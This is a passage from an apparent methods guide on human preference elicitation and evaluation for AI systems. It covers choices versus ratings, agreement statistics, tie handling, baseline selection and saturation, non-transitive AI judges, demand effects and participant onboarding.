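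The evidence for this is weaker when people give ratings, because the ratings-trained model then led by only 0.7 points, far too small a difference to be reliable with 553 prompts. So the experiment mainly shows that an advantage found with choices can vanish when people give ratings. Ratings may simply be less sensitive to differences, since they produce more ties and each tie counts as half a win for both sides. But lower sensitivity should also have shrunk the gain from training on ratings, and that gain hardly changed. Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and with a different training method, so it is probably not due to chance, though its size for current models is unknown.

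A developer that trains its model on choices and then reports a win rate from choices may therefore favor that model over a rival trained on ratings. The developer could check this cheaply by also collecting a few hundred ratings.

### Whether pairs are more reliable

Researchers often recommend pairs on the grounds that people agree more when judging them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats this claim and gives the usual reason, that choosing between two responses is mentally simpler than scoring one. Few who repeat the claim have compared the formats on the same material.

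Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared pairs with ratings in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*. They had language models answer worries about vaccines by appealing to an opinion the reader already held. For example, one response compared a vaccine to a voice-controlled digital assistant, which makes things easier and safer. They randomly assigned online workers either to score how well each response was tailored, from 1 to 5, or to compare two responses. Agreement was 57.3% for pairs and 44.2% for scores, and they used pairs from then on.

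These percentages are not directly comparable, because people agree by luck more often when they have fewer options. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the workers comparing pairs had two equally likely options, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be (0.573 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.15. With five equally likely scores, chance agreement would be 20%, and kappa would be (0.442 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.30. By this measure, the scores would be about twice as reliable as the pairs, although their raw agreement was lower.

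However, workers comparing pairs could also answer "equal", so they had three options. If these were equally likely, kappa for the pairs would be 0.36, again higher than for the scores. But only 8.5% of answers were ties. The 44.2% also seems to be how often workers' scores implied the same result, either a win for one of the responses or a tie, and 19.5% of those results were ties. Given these tie rates, and assuming that the two responses won equally often, kappa is about 0.26 for pairs and 0.13 for scores.

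| Assumption about the options | Kappa for pairs | Kappa for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two for pairs, five for scores, all equally likely | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Three for pairs, five for scores, all equally likely | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Three for both, with the reported shares of ties | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The last row fits the paper's description best, so pairs were probably more reliable in this study, but that doesn't make them more reliable in general. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed about equally in both formats. The choice of participants may matter more than the format. When Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the 8% of workers who had done best on a tutorial, and paid them more, agreement on pairs rose to 73.2%. The new responses also came from stronger models, so selection may not explain the whole increase.

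Data cleaning can have an even larger effect on a published agreement figure. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.49 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotators' preferences for each pair, discarded pairs where those three still differed widely, and removed pairs with no overall winner. This filtering may make the data better for training, but discarding disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure is not evidence in favour of the answer format.

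A developer who chooses ratings also has to decide how many points the scale should have. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 people and six language models used three scales, and the two groups' scores matched best on the scale from 0 to 5. That is a reason to use this scale if an AI judge will later replace people, but the match doesn't mean that the scale captures people's opinions best.

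### Strength of preference

Many comparison pages ask how much better the preferred response is. Wang and colleagues offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, plus "neither response is valid". Asking about the strength of a preference requires no extra reading and seems to yield useful information. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens, with "better" and "much better" on each side and no neutral option. Choices marked "much better" matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those marked "better". Each person took 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. Pairs of long text responses would take longer.

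However, participants used the strength options very differently. One marked fewer than 1% of preferences as "much better" and another marked almost 94%. If a developer gives "much better" answers three times the weight of other answers, the second person will have nearly three times as much influence as the first. The developer could fix this by adjusting the weights so that everyone has equal influence, but that would not make "much better" mean the same thing to everyone.

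The standard way to train a reward model doesn't use the strength of a preference, though some developers, like Bai and colleagues, use it to discard the weakest preferences. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of keeping more of this information, scoring "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3.

The first way is to subtract the strength of the preference from the score difference before calculating the penalty. A "much better" response, with a strength of 3, then has to score well over 3 points higher to avoid a substantial penalty. The second way is to multiply the ordinary penalty by the strength. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the ordinary penalty is 0.31. For a "much better" response, the first method raises this to 2.13 and the second to 0.94. There is no reason to expect "much better" to correspond to a particular number of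 points, as the first method assumes. The second assumes only that clearer preferences should count for more.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each method, and with ratings, on the same prompts and responses. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model has to score the better response higher:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
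|---|---|
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Choices with a required gap | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The scores are close, and a difference of a few tenths means little. The results give no evidence that choices are better training data than ratings, but using preference strength as a weight did help. Training on both formats together did best, which suits a page that asks for both.

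Participants also explained their preferences in writing. Wang and colleagues trained another kind of model to write such an explanation before naming the winner. It scored 88.1, while a version trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Explanations can help a developer understand the data or catch careless participants, but in this test they were not worth collecting for training.

### What happens without a tie button

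In some pairs, neither response is better. *Amulet* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's preference data in which the two responses are "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!", and calls for a "tie" label in such datasets. Without one, an arbitrary pick is recorded the same way as a strong preference.

Without a tie option, the effect on the data depends on how people choose between equally good responses. If they choose at random, each side wins about half of these pairs. The win rate is then the same on average as if ties were recorded and counted as half a win for each side, but it is noisier.

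A shared habit for breaking ties causes more trouble. Suppose 30% of pairs are equal in every way participants care about, and everyone picks the longer response in those pairs. If the longer response wins half of the remaining pairs, it wins 65% of all comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score difference of 0.62. The reward model learns that people like length, even though participants used it only to break ties. If a tie button had been available and the developer had left out the ties, the longer response would have won 50% of the remaining comparisons.

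Forced choice can capture faint preferences that participants would not report if they could choose a tie. For example, they may have a real but slight preference for longer responses. Wang and colleagues left out the tie button to discourage participants from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. They had no comparison group with the button to test whether this worked.

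*GenArena* (2026) describes such a test with an AI judge comparing generated images. When the judge could declare a tie, it did so in nearly 40% of cases where people had seen a clear winner. Removing the option raised its accuracy on the pairs with a clear winner from 54.9% to 83.9%. These figures exclude pairs that people considered equal, which a judge that has to name a winner always gets wrong. The test also provides little evidence about whether people would call ties as readily.

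The share of ties varies widely. It was 8.5% in the vaccine study, while the combined answers of Bansal and colleagues' workers produced ties for 31% of pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the median share of ties was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched models. Ties are therefore evidence that two models are close, and a forced choice discards that evidence.

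The developer then has to decide how to count ties. If the first model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, the second wins 35 and 20 are ties, the first model's win rate is 56% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Counting ties as losses for the first model lowers its win rate to 45%, which makes it look like the worse model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares these three methods and finds that its main conclusion, that telling closely matched models apart takes thousands of judgments, holds under all of them. For training, developers usually discard ties, as Bansal and colleagues did, because the standard penalty can only be calculated when one answer wins. Extended versions of the Bradley–Terry formula can use ties because they include a probability for them.

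If an interface has no tie button, having several people judge each pair can recover some of the lost information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, participants couldn't call a tie, but 22% of pairs had no overall winner because participants disagreed. However, a split can also mean that people have strong and opposite tastes, and a shared habit such as picking the longer response won't produce a split even when the responses are equally good.

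People may click a tie button because both responses are good, because both are useless, or because they can't judge. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a page with separate buttons for "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". This separates bad pairs from good ones, but a click on the second button doesn't show whether both responses were bad, which calls for a better model, or the participant couldn't judge, which calls for a different participant. Splitting that button in two would take almost no effort.

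### Judging several outputs at once

Choosing the best and worst of four toasts settles five of the six pairs. The best one beats the other three, and the two in the middle beat the worst. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown, and participants often find that the hardest part of a full ranking. The participant still has to read all four toasts and keep them in mind. The five results come from only two decisions, so if someone misreads the toast they call best, three results may be wrong. An analysis that treats the five as independent judgments will make the findings look more certain than they are.

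In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let participants compare whole groups of short videos of simulated robots. One part of the screen showed a circular chart that placed similar videos together, and the other showed two groups side by side. Participants could select groups from the chart, move videos between them and say which group was closer to the desired behaviour. The software turned each answer into as many pairs of individual videos as there were videos in the larger group.

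Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning tried this interface and an ordinary pairwise one, with half starting on each. They spent 21 minutes with each interface teaching a one-legged robot to hop to the right, and produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs. The researchers had a formula for how well the robot was doing, so they could also count mistakes, which made up 10.8% of preferences with groups and 12.8% with pairs. Robots trained from the group comparisons performed better on average, but with only ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

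Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, and the pairwise one as easier to use. The participant whose robot did best in the study still described pairs as "less cognitively demanding". The group interface's extra effort may be worthwhile for a specialist with an hour to spare, but it is less worthwhile for online workers who stay for ten minutes and would spend much of that time learning the chart.

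The 86.7% is also based on the number of pairs the software generated, not the number of decisions people made. In a separate simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues limited every method to the same number of preferences. When the software chose which groups to compare, the resulting robots were worse than those trained from pairs. When a simulated person chose the groups, the robots were slightly better, but not significantly. Group comparison therefore seems to help mainly by producing more data, and perhaps by letting people choose what to compare.

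This would be harder to do with text. People can take in several short videos of a robot falling over at a glance, but they have to read eight wedding toasts one by one, so judging the toasts as a group saves clicks but not reading time. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 videos per round and doubt that their design would scale to the much wider range of outputs from language models.

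## Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the output, system or interface that a developer's own is compared against, and what the developer can claim from the result depends on it. Suppose a system interviews a wedding guest about the couple and then writes a toast, and participants prefer its toasts 80% of the time. This is impressive if the other toasts came from the best rival product, but not if they came from a three-year-old model with a one-line prompt.

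### What each kind of baseline can show

| Baseline | In the toast example | What a win supports |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | Last year's version of the system | The system has improved |
| A plain prompt | The same model, asked only for a wedding toast | The extra engineering is worth having |
| A human-written answer | A toast by a real best man | People like the output more than that kind of writer's work |
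| A strong competitor | The best rival product | Users have a reason to switch |
| The system with one part removed | The same system without the interview | The interview helps |
| The ordinary interface, for a new elicitation method | A text box where the guest describes the couple | The new way of asking gets more useful answers |

Beating last year's version shows that the system has improved, but not which changes helped or whether it is better than a rival's. Beating a plain prompt is a modest achievement, but a system that can't do it isn't worth its extra cost. Human-written baselines range from professional work to hurried website comments. Bai and colleagues' best model beat professional writers about 57% of the time, and it would probably have done much better against amateurs.

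One study can use several baselines to rule out different explanations. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) describes a system that writes stories for a particular reader. A language model describes the reader's taste from their past choices or reviews and turns the description into a list of criteria. It then criticises and revises a draft up to seven times. An AI judge preferred these stories to ones written from a plain prompt 98% of the time.

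On its own, that result might only mean that it helps to know something about the reader. The system also won 67% of comparisons with a prompt that simply included the reader's history, but that advantage could have come from the extra revisions. So Ueda and Takayanagi added Self-Refine, a competing method that revised as many times but used the same criteria for every reader. The full system beat it 83% of the time. Together, the three results are decent evidence that tailoring the revisions to the reader helps.

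They also tested the system with parts removed. The full version beat a version without the reader's own criteria 69% of the time, but it beat a version without the description of the reader's taste only 51% of the time, which is nearly a tie. When neither version had the criteria, the one with the description won 67% of the time. The description seems to help only when the criteria are missing, so a developer who removes one part at a time can misjudge what a part contributes.

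Fourteen graduate students also ranked stories from three of the methods. The average ranks were 1.35 for the full system, 1.98 for Self-Refine and 2.67 for the prompt with the reader's history, where 1 is best. The students did not see the reduced versions, so the evidence about individual parts comes only from the AI judge.

### Baselines that almost always lose

A weak baseline makes good systems hard to tell apart because they all beat it nearly every time, an effect called saturation. Suppose the baseline has a Bradley–Terry score of 0, system A has 3.0 and system B has 3.4. A then beats the baseline 1/(1 + e^−3.0), or 95.3%, of the time, and B beats it 96.8% of the time. B is about 70 Elo points better than A, but their win rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

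If A's win rate is p and B's is q, the number of judgments the developer needs for each system is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 combines two conventional standards, a 5% two-sided test, which wrongly shows a difference between equal systems one time in twenty, and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With these win rates, n is about 2,600, so the developer needs about 5,200 judgments in all.

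If participants compare A and B directly, B should win 59.9% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from an even split takes about 200 judgments (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.099²). The two systems haven't changed, so the reduction in judgments comes from dropping the baseline.

| Baseline's score | A's win rate | B's win rate | Judgments needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 5,200 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 2,200 |
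| 2 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 1,100 |
| 3.2 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 780 |
| No baseline: A against B | 40.1% | 59.9% | 200 |

Even a baseline halfway between the two systems requires about four times as many judgments as a direct comparison. A baseline that is too strong is as bad as one that is too weak. Against a baseline with a score of 6.4, A would win 3.2% of the time and B 4.7%, and the developer would again need 5,200 judgments. These sample sizes are for independent judgments, so a study in which each participant judges many pairs needs more of them.

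The story-writing results show saturation. In a direct comparison, the full system beat a version with neither the description nor the criteria 81% of the time. Against the plain prompt, however, the full system won 98% of the time and the reduced version won 95%, so someone who saw only those two figures might decide that the description and criteria weren't worth including.

Benchmarks that rank many models nevertheless tend to use a single shared baseline, because comparing every pair takes far more comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how this shortcut affects rankings by AI judges. They had each judge compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. This took 173,250 comparisons per judge, against about 16,500 with a shared baseline. They then used each model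 in turn as the baseline and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

When the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, the two rankings put about 98% of model pairs in the same order. When it was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, they agreed on about 91%. The judge preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so on those prompts the other models could differ only in how badly they lost. Very weak baselines also did poorly.

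Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the AI judge's rankings with one based on human votes in a public arena. With the best baseline, the judge put about 79% of pairs in the same order as the human voters did, compared with 66% when o3 was the baseline. The choice of baseline mattered, but even with the best one, the judge's ranking differed from the voters' on about a fifth of pairs.

They calculate that the benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to separate closely matched models. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where two models' results differ, a one-sided test needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference. Results differ on only some prompts, so the benchmark would need 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and 1,372 with o3. If the better model instead does better on 60% of the prompts where results differ, 341 prompts in total would be enough even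 with o3.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a shared baseline when there are three or fewer models, or when the question already has a natural point of comparison. With more models, they recommend a mediocre baseline. The same reasoning should hold for human participants, whose judgments cost far more. A developer choosing between two versions of the toast system should show people both. Learning whether either version writes better toasts than a best man requires a separate comparison.

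### When the ranking depends on the baseline

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system one score, which implies that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Real preferences can be non-transitive, with C beating A.

This can happen even if every participant is consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank a funny toast, a moving one and a short one.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
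|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Funny | Moving | Short |
| Ben | Moving | Short | Funny |
| Chloe | Short | Funny | Moving |

The funny toast beats the moving one by two votes to one, the moving one beats the short one, and the short one beats the funny one. If the developer uses the moving toast as the baseline, the funny toast wins 67% and the short one 33%, so the funny toast looks best. The short toast looks best if the baseline is the funny one, and the moving toast looks best if the baseline is the short one. The choice of baseline therefore determines which toast looks best, even though the votes stay the same.

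A single person's preferences can also be non-transitive. If people partly construct their preferences from what they notice, they may focus on length when comparing one pair of outputs and on humour when comparing another.

#### AI judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. They chose sets of three models and had an AI judge compare all three pairs on each prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of prompts produced non-transitive preferences, and the rate was highest when all three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, 21% to 23% of prompts did.

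Much of this came from position effects. The judge sometimes changed its answer when the researchers swapped the two responses, and cycles were far more common on the prompts where this happened. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference, so position effects were not the only cause.

Xu and colleagues found no full cycles among 20 models when they showed each pair of outputs in both orders and averaged over all prompts, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, the judge chose GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o equally often when comparing them, and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points by the Bradley–Terry formula.

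Inconsistencies of this size are enough to reorder a close ranking. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of models had the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of models had the same position in any given pair of rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute this to non-transitivity, but saturation and the limited number of prompts would also make neighbouring models swap places. With rankings adjusted for length, comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model only modestly improved the rank correlation with human voters, from 0.82 to 0.86 (Kendall's, for which 1 is perfect agreement).

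The story-writing study contains a much larger inconsistency. The version with neither the description nor the criteria beat the plain prompt 95% of the time, and the prompt with the reader's history beat it 80% of the time. Given these figures, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the first would beat the second 83% of the time, but it did so only 41% of the time.

This is probably because the reduced system revises the story that the plain prompt produced. The judge is then comparing two versions of the same story, and even small improvements can win nearly every time. The history prompt produces a different story, which some readers will like less however well it suits the history. Ueda and Takayanagi also discarded comparisons in which the judge's choice changed when the order of the stories changed, on average 499 of 955, so the three win rates may be based on different stories. Either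 way, a system's win rate over its own first draft is a poor guide to how it would do against anything else.

#### Human judges

These results all come from AI judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that biases may make human preferences non-transitive too, but did not measure this. Position effects may be smaller or larger in people than in GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to people.

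A developer can check for non-transitivity among three systems by having participants compare all three pairs, then using two of the win rates to predict the third. If the prediction is clearly wrong, the developer should publish all three win rates, because a single ranking would hide the discrepancy.

### AI answers against real people's answers

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used human-written answers as their baseline. They collected answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and had language models answer the same questions. For a plain version of the AI answers, they prompted the model for a given level of popularity. For another version, they also showed the model a real answer as an example. For a rewritten version, they used software to find passages that explained too much and a model to replace them.

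A hundred university students judged 400 pairs of answers, each containing one from an AI and one from a real user. The page showed the answers in random order, without authors or vote counts. For each pair, the students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

| AI answer | Pairs | Majority found it more human-like | Majority preferred it |
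|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| With an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Rewritten | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% |

Students recognised the plain AI answers nearly every time but usually preferred them. A developer who asked only which answer seemed more human would have concluded that the AI performed much worse. Asking both questions shows that an answer didn't have to sound human to be preferred, at least by these students.

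The study provides much weaker evidence about which AI version is better. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred share is 52% to 68% for the plain version and 59% to 75% for the rewritten one, and the researchers treat the result as supportive rather than decisive. A hundred votes make each pair's result more reliable but don't add pairs. If the true win rates were 60.4% and 67.4%, detecting the difference would take more than 700 pairs for each version. Comparing the two versions directly would take about 350 pairs in all, if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

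It also matters whose answers the AI is compared with. The researchers' benchmark includes real answers at four levels of popularity, so the students probably compared some AI answers with human answers that few readers had liked. Winning those comparisons doesn't show that an AI answer would also beat the top-ranked human answer.

Hiding the authors' names also failed to hide which answers came from a machine. A student's admiration or distrust of AI could therefore have influenced their choice. Asking about human-likeness on the same page probably drew more attention to where each answer came from, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this effect. They could have avoided it by giving the two questions to different students, or by collecting all the preferences before asking about human-likeness.

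### Testing an elicitation method by later decisions

New elicitation methods need a different kind of test, because participants may not be able to compare what two methods produce. For example, a text box produces a paragraph about someone's tastes, while a series of comparisons produces a list of choices. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead measured how well each method's results predicted each participant's later decisions.

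Their method, generative elicitation, has a language model ask the questions. GPT-4 interviewed participants for five minutes about one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, GPT-4 made up examples for participants to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Each question could build on earlier answers.

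Participants then answered yes or no to new cases, such as whether they would read a particular article. GPT-4 read the interview and estimated the probability of a yes in each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved on GPT-4's score without an interview, and how quickly it improved.

The main baseline was a text box in which participants described their preferences in a short paragraph. For articles, two more baselines had participants label either random articles or articles chosen to cover many topics. Altogether 388 people took part, usually 20 to 30 for each method and topic.

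The interviews generally did better than having no information, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the made-up examples. The interviews did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every setting, but the bread study had too few participants to establish the difference. For articles, the interviews did significantly better than both kinds of labelling.

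Participants' paragraphs about email addresses slightly worsened GPT-4's predictions, though this may be chance. But one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who wrote paragraphs about articles first rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. People often can't state a rule that matches what they will choose, which is a good reason to test an elicitation method on their choices.

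This test has weaknesses of its own. Participants could look back at their interview while answering the new cases, and anyone who tried to be consistent would have made the method look more accurate. Li and colleagues told them not to follow earlier answers that conflicted with their intuition, but couldn't check whether they complied. GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so its interviews may suit GPT-4 better than they would suit another model.

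Being interviewed could also change what people want. The researchers compared the share of yes answers to each test case between people who had been interviewed and people who had written a paragraph, and found no clear shift. This suggests that interviews don't cause large changes in one direction, but the shares could also stay the same if some people moved towards yes and others towards no.

### Unequal effort

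A baseline of the right kind can still be unfair, probably most often because of unequal prompt effort. Suppose a developer spends weeks adjusting the new system's prompt and a minute writing the baseline's. If the new system wins, the developer can't tell how much of the win came from the system and how much from the extra work on its prompt.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested for this with automatic measurements instead of human judges. They scored answers for logic, emotion and expression, and measured how far the AI answers were from real ones. For one model, their rewriting method reduced this distance by 74.9%, while showing the model an example reduced it by 49.2%. Also telling the model with the example which website it was writing for increased the reduction only to 52.0%, so the missing context explained little of the difference.

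Length made more difference. The rewritten answers were 71% as long as the plain ones, while the answers written with an example were 91% as long. When the researchers cut the answers written with an example to 69%, the reduction rose from 49.2% to 57.3%. Nearly a third of the rewriting method's lead had therefore come from the difference in length. Nobody repeated the human comparison with lengths matched, so it is unclear how much length affected the students' choices.

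Extra computing or interaction time can have a similar effect. The story-writing system revised its draft up to seven times, while the plain prompt produced only one draft. Self-Refine was the fairer baseline because it had the same number of revisions. In the elicitation study, the chatbot asked questions for five minutes, but people writing a paragraph could submit it earlier. If they stopped after two minutes, the interview may have done better partly because it kept people thinking for longer. Measuring accuracy minute by minute helps, but it can't show what the writers would have added if prompted to continue.

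New interfaces also tend to look better than the baseline. If the toast interview has smooth animations and the text box is plain, participants may enjoy the interview more and put more effort into it. The developer should build both in the same style, with equally clear instructions and the same time to practise, unless the claim is about the finished products, in which case the polish is part of what participants are judging.

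### Participants who guess which system is new

Participants in studies often try to produce the result that researchers seem to want. Psychologists call the cues that reveal this result demand characteristics, and their influence on behaviour a demand effect. Someone comparing two systems who guesses which is new may favour it out of politeness, or because they expect new systems to be better.

Suppose two systems are equally good, but 20% of participants work out which is new and always choose it. The rest split evenly, so the new system wins 60% of comparisons. Randomising which side each system appears on doesn't help, because the participants who recognise the new system choose it on either side.

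The risk of demand effects, where participants respond the way they think the researchers want, is greatest when the same people try both interfaces and one is obviously unusual. Demand effects could explain some of the higher efficiency ratings that participants in Kompatscher and colleagues' study gave the group interface. They are less likely to explain the slightly lower error rate, because the researchers counted errors with a formula.

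Li and colleagues limited demand effects in several ways. Most importantly, each participant used only one method and judged articles, situations or email addresses instead of the method itself. All groups also read that the researchers were "testing a system", so the wording gave none of them a special reason to rate it kindly. The ratings of mental effort are more vulnerable to demand effects. People who wrote a paragraph rated how demanding their own work ("writing your answer") was, while everyone else, including those who labelled articles, rated interacting with a product ("the chatbot").

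Developers can remove product names and version numbers, use the same layout for both systems, and tell participants that both are candidates. At the end, they can ask participants which system they thought was new and check whether those who guessed correctly preferred it more often. This comparison is imperfect because people may assume the system they liked better is the new one.

A more direct test is to include some pairs in which both responses come from the same system and randomly label one of them "new version". If participants choose the labelled response much more than half the time, they are responding to the label. An open label probably influences participants more than their own guess about which response is new, so the result gives the developer a rough upper limit on the effect of guessing.

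## Preparing participants: instructions, practice and screening

Designers can decide what participants learn before a study starts, though they can't control everything participants guess about it. This onboarding includes the consent form, the stated purpose, the instructions, and any examples, practice and tests that come before the first counted judgment.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a language model could predict a person's choices from that person's earlier ones. This required participants who would take the task seriously, so they used 32 professional annotators from their own institution. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both.

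He and colleagues first explained the study's goals, the procedure and how they would handle the data. They told participants that they could withdraw at any time without penalty, which matters more than usual when participants work for the institution running the study. Participants then learned to use the system in a live Zoom session or from a recorded video, depending on when they joined. Next, they completed ten practice items, which the team reviewed to make sure everyone understood the interface and the task. The team doesn't mention a pass mark for these items.

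For each task, a participant judged 100 pairs in ten batches. For each pair, they chose one response or "neutral". Later, they watched a replay of their own actions on the page and explained the choice aloud. Choosing took just under a minute per pair and explaining took about five minutes, so a batch of ten took about an hour. Participants could ask questions at any point and stop after any batch.

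A developer with thousands of online workers can't hold a video call with each one, but could copy the practice items and the breaks. Mixing live and recorded tutorials is riskier in a study that compares groups, because people who can ask questions may understand the task better. The designer should at least record which type of tutorial each participant had.

Even after this preparation, participants differed in how often they used the neutral button. Those who chose it often when judging helpfulness also tended to choose it often when judging harmlessness (correlation 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks). A designer with a definite idea of what counts as a tie could include an example in the practice items. If the designer wants participants' own sense of when two responses are equally good, this variation is part of the result.

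### What participants think their answers are for

An honest consent form has to state the study's purpose, and knowing the purpose can change people's answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so someone who only wants money should accept even a poor offer.

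Participants responded to proposals from other people or from an AI. The researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, people who thought they were training the AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts between $1 and $6.

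Participants who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour even when the researchers invited them to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, but some participants may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, designers can't assume that telling people their answers no longer train an AI will undo the effect, and participants may carry it over from someone else's study.

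It is less clear why people do this. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish an intuitive response driven by social norms from a deliberate attempt to gain something. Asking people to choose what they like, rather than what an AI ought to learn, is more likely to work if they are teaching deliberately.

These experiments are good evidence that the stated purpose can matter, but they don't show how much it matters for comparisons of chatbot answers. Few people have a norm about travel itineraries like the one most share against unfair offers. The effect is probably larger for rudeness and political bias, where many people have views about how an AI should behave.

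Hiding the purpose would defeat the point of consent. A developer who needs data for both training and evaluation could instead measure how the stated purpose affects answers, by randomly assigning participants to one of the two uses and truthfully telling them which. The developer would then have to keep the evaluation group's answers out of training.

### Instructions, examples and practice

Participants often misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe how researchers have dealt with this. Some run studies in person, where they can correct a misunderstanding on the spot. Others write extensive guidelines or answer participants' questions by chat.

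Longer preparation tires participants. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of work, but survey researchers have found that people answer very differently late in a long questionnaire. Showing items in a random order at least prevents the same ones from always coming last.

Worked examples can teach participants rules the designer didn't intend. If the only example shows a short wedding toast beating a long one, some participants will conclude that short toasts are better. Adding a pair in which the long toast wins, and another in which length makes no difference, would make that conclusion less likely.

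#### Partial return and regret

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) provides detailed evidence on how practice affects people's choices. Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and said which they preferred. The paper's main example pairs a path that ends with more points with one that shows better driving. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, a red marker.

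A participant could judge the paths by *partial return*, the points earned during the clip, or by *regret*, the points lost by not playing as well as possible:

regret = best total from the start − (points so far + best further points from where the path ends)

Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best total is 50 − 5 = 45. Each path in the pair lasts three moves. One goes away from the goal and ends on a coin eight moves from it. The other goes straight towards the goal and ends two moves from it.

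| | Coin path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best further points | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The coin path has the higher partial return, and the goal path has the lower regret. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the coin path if they judge by partial return, and fewer than 1% will if they judge by regret.

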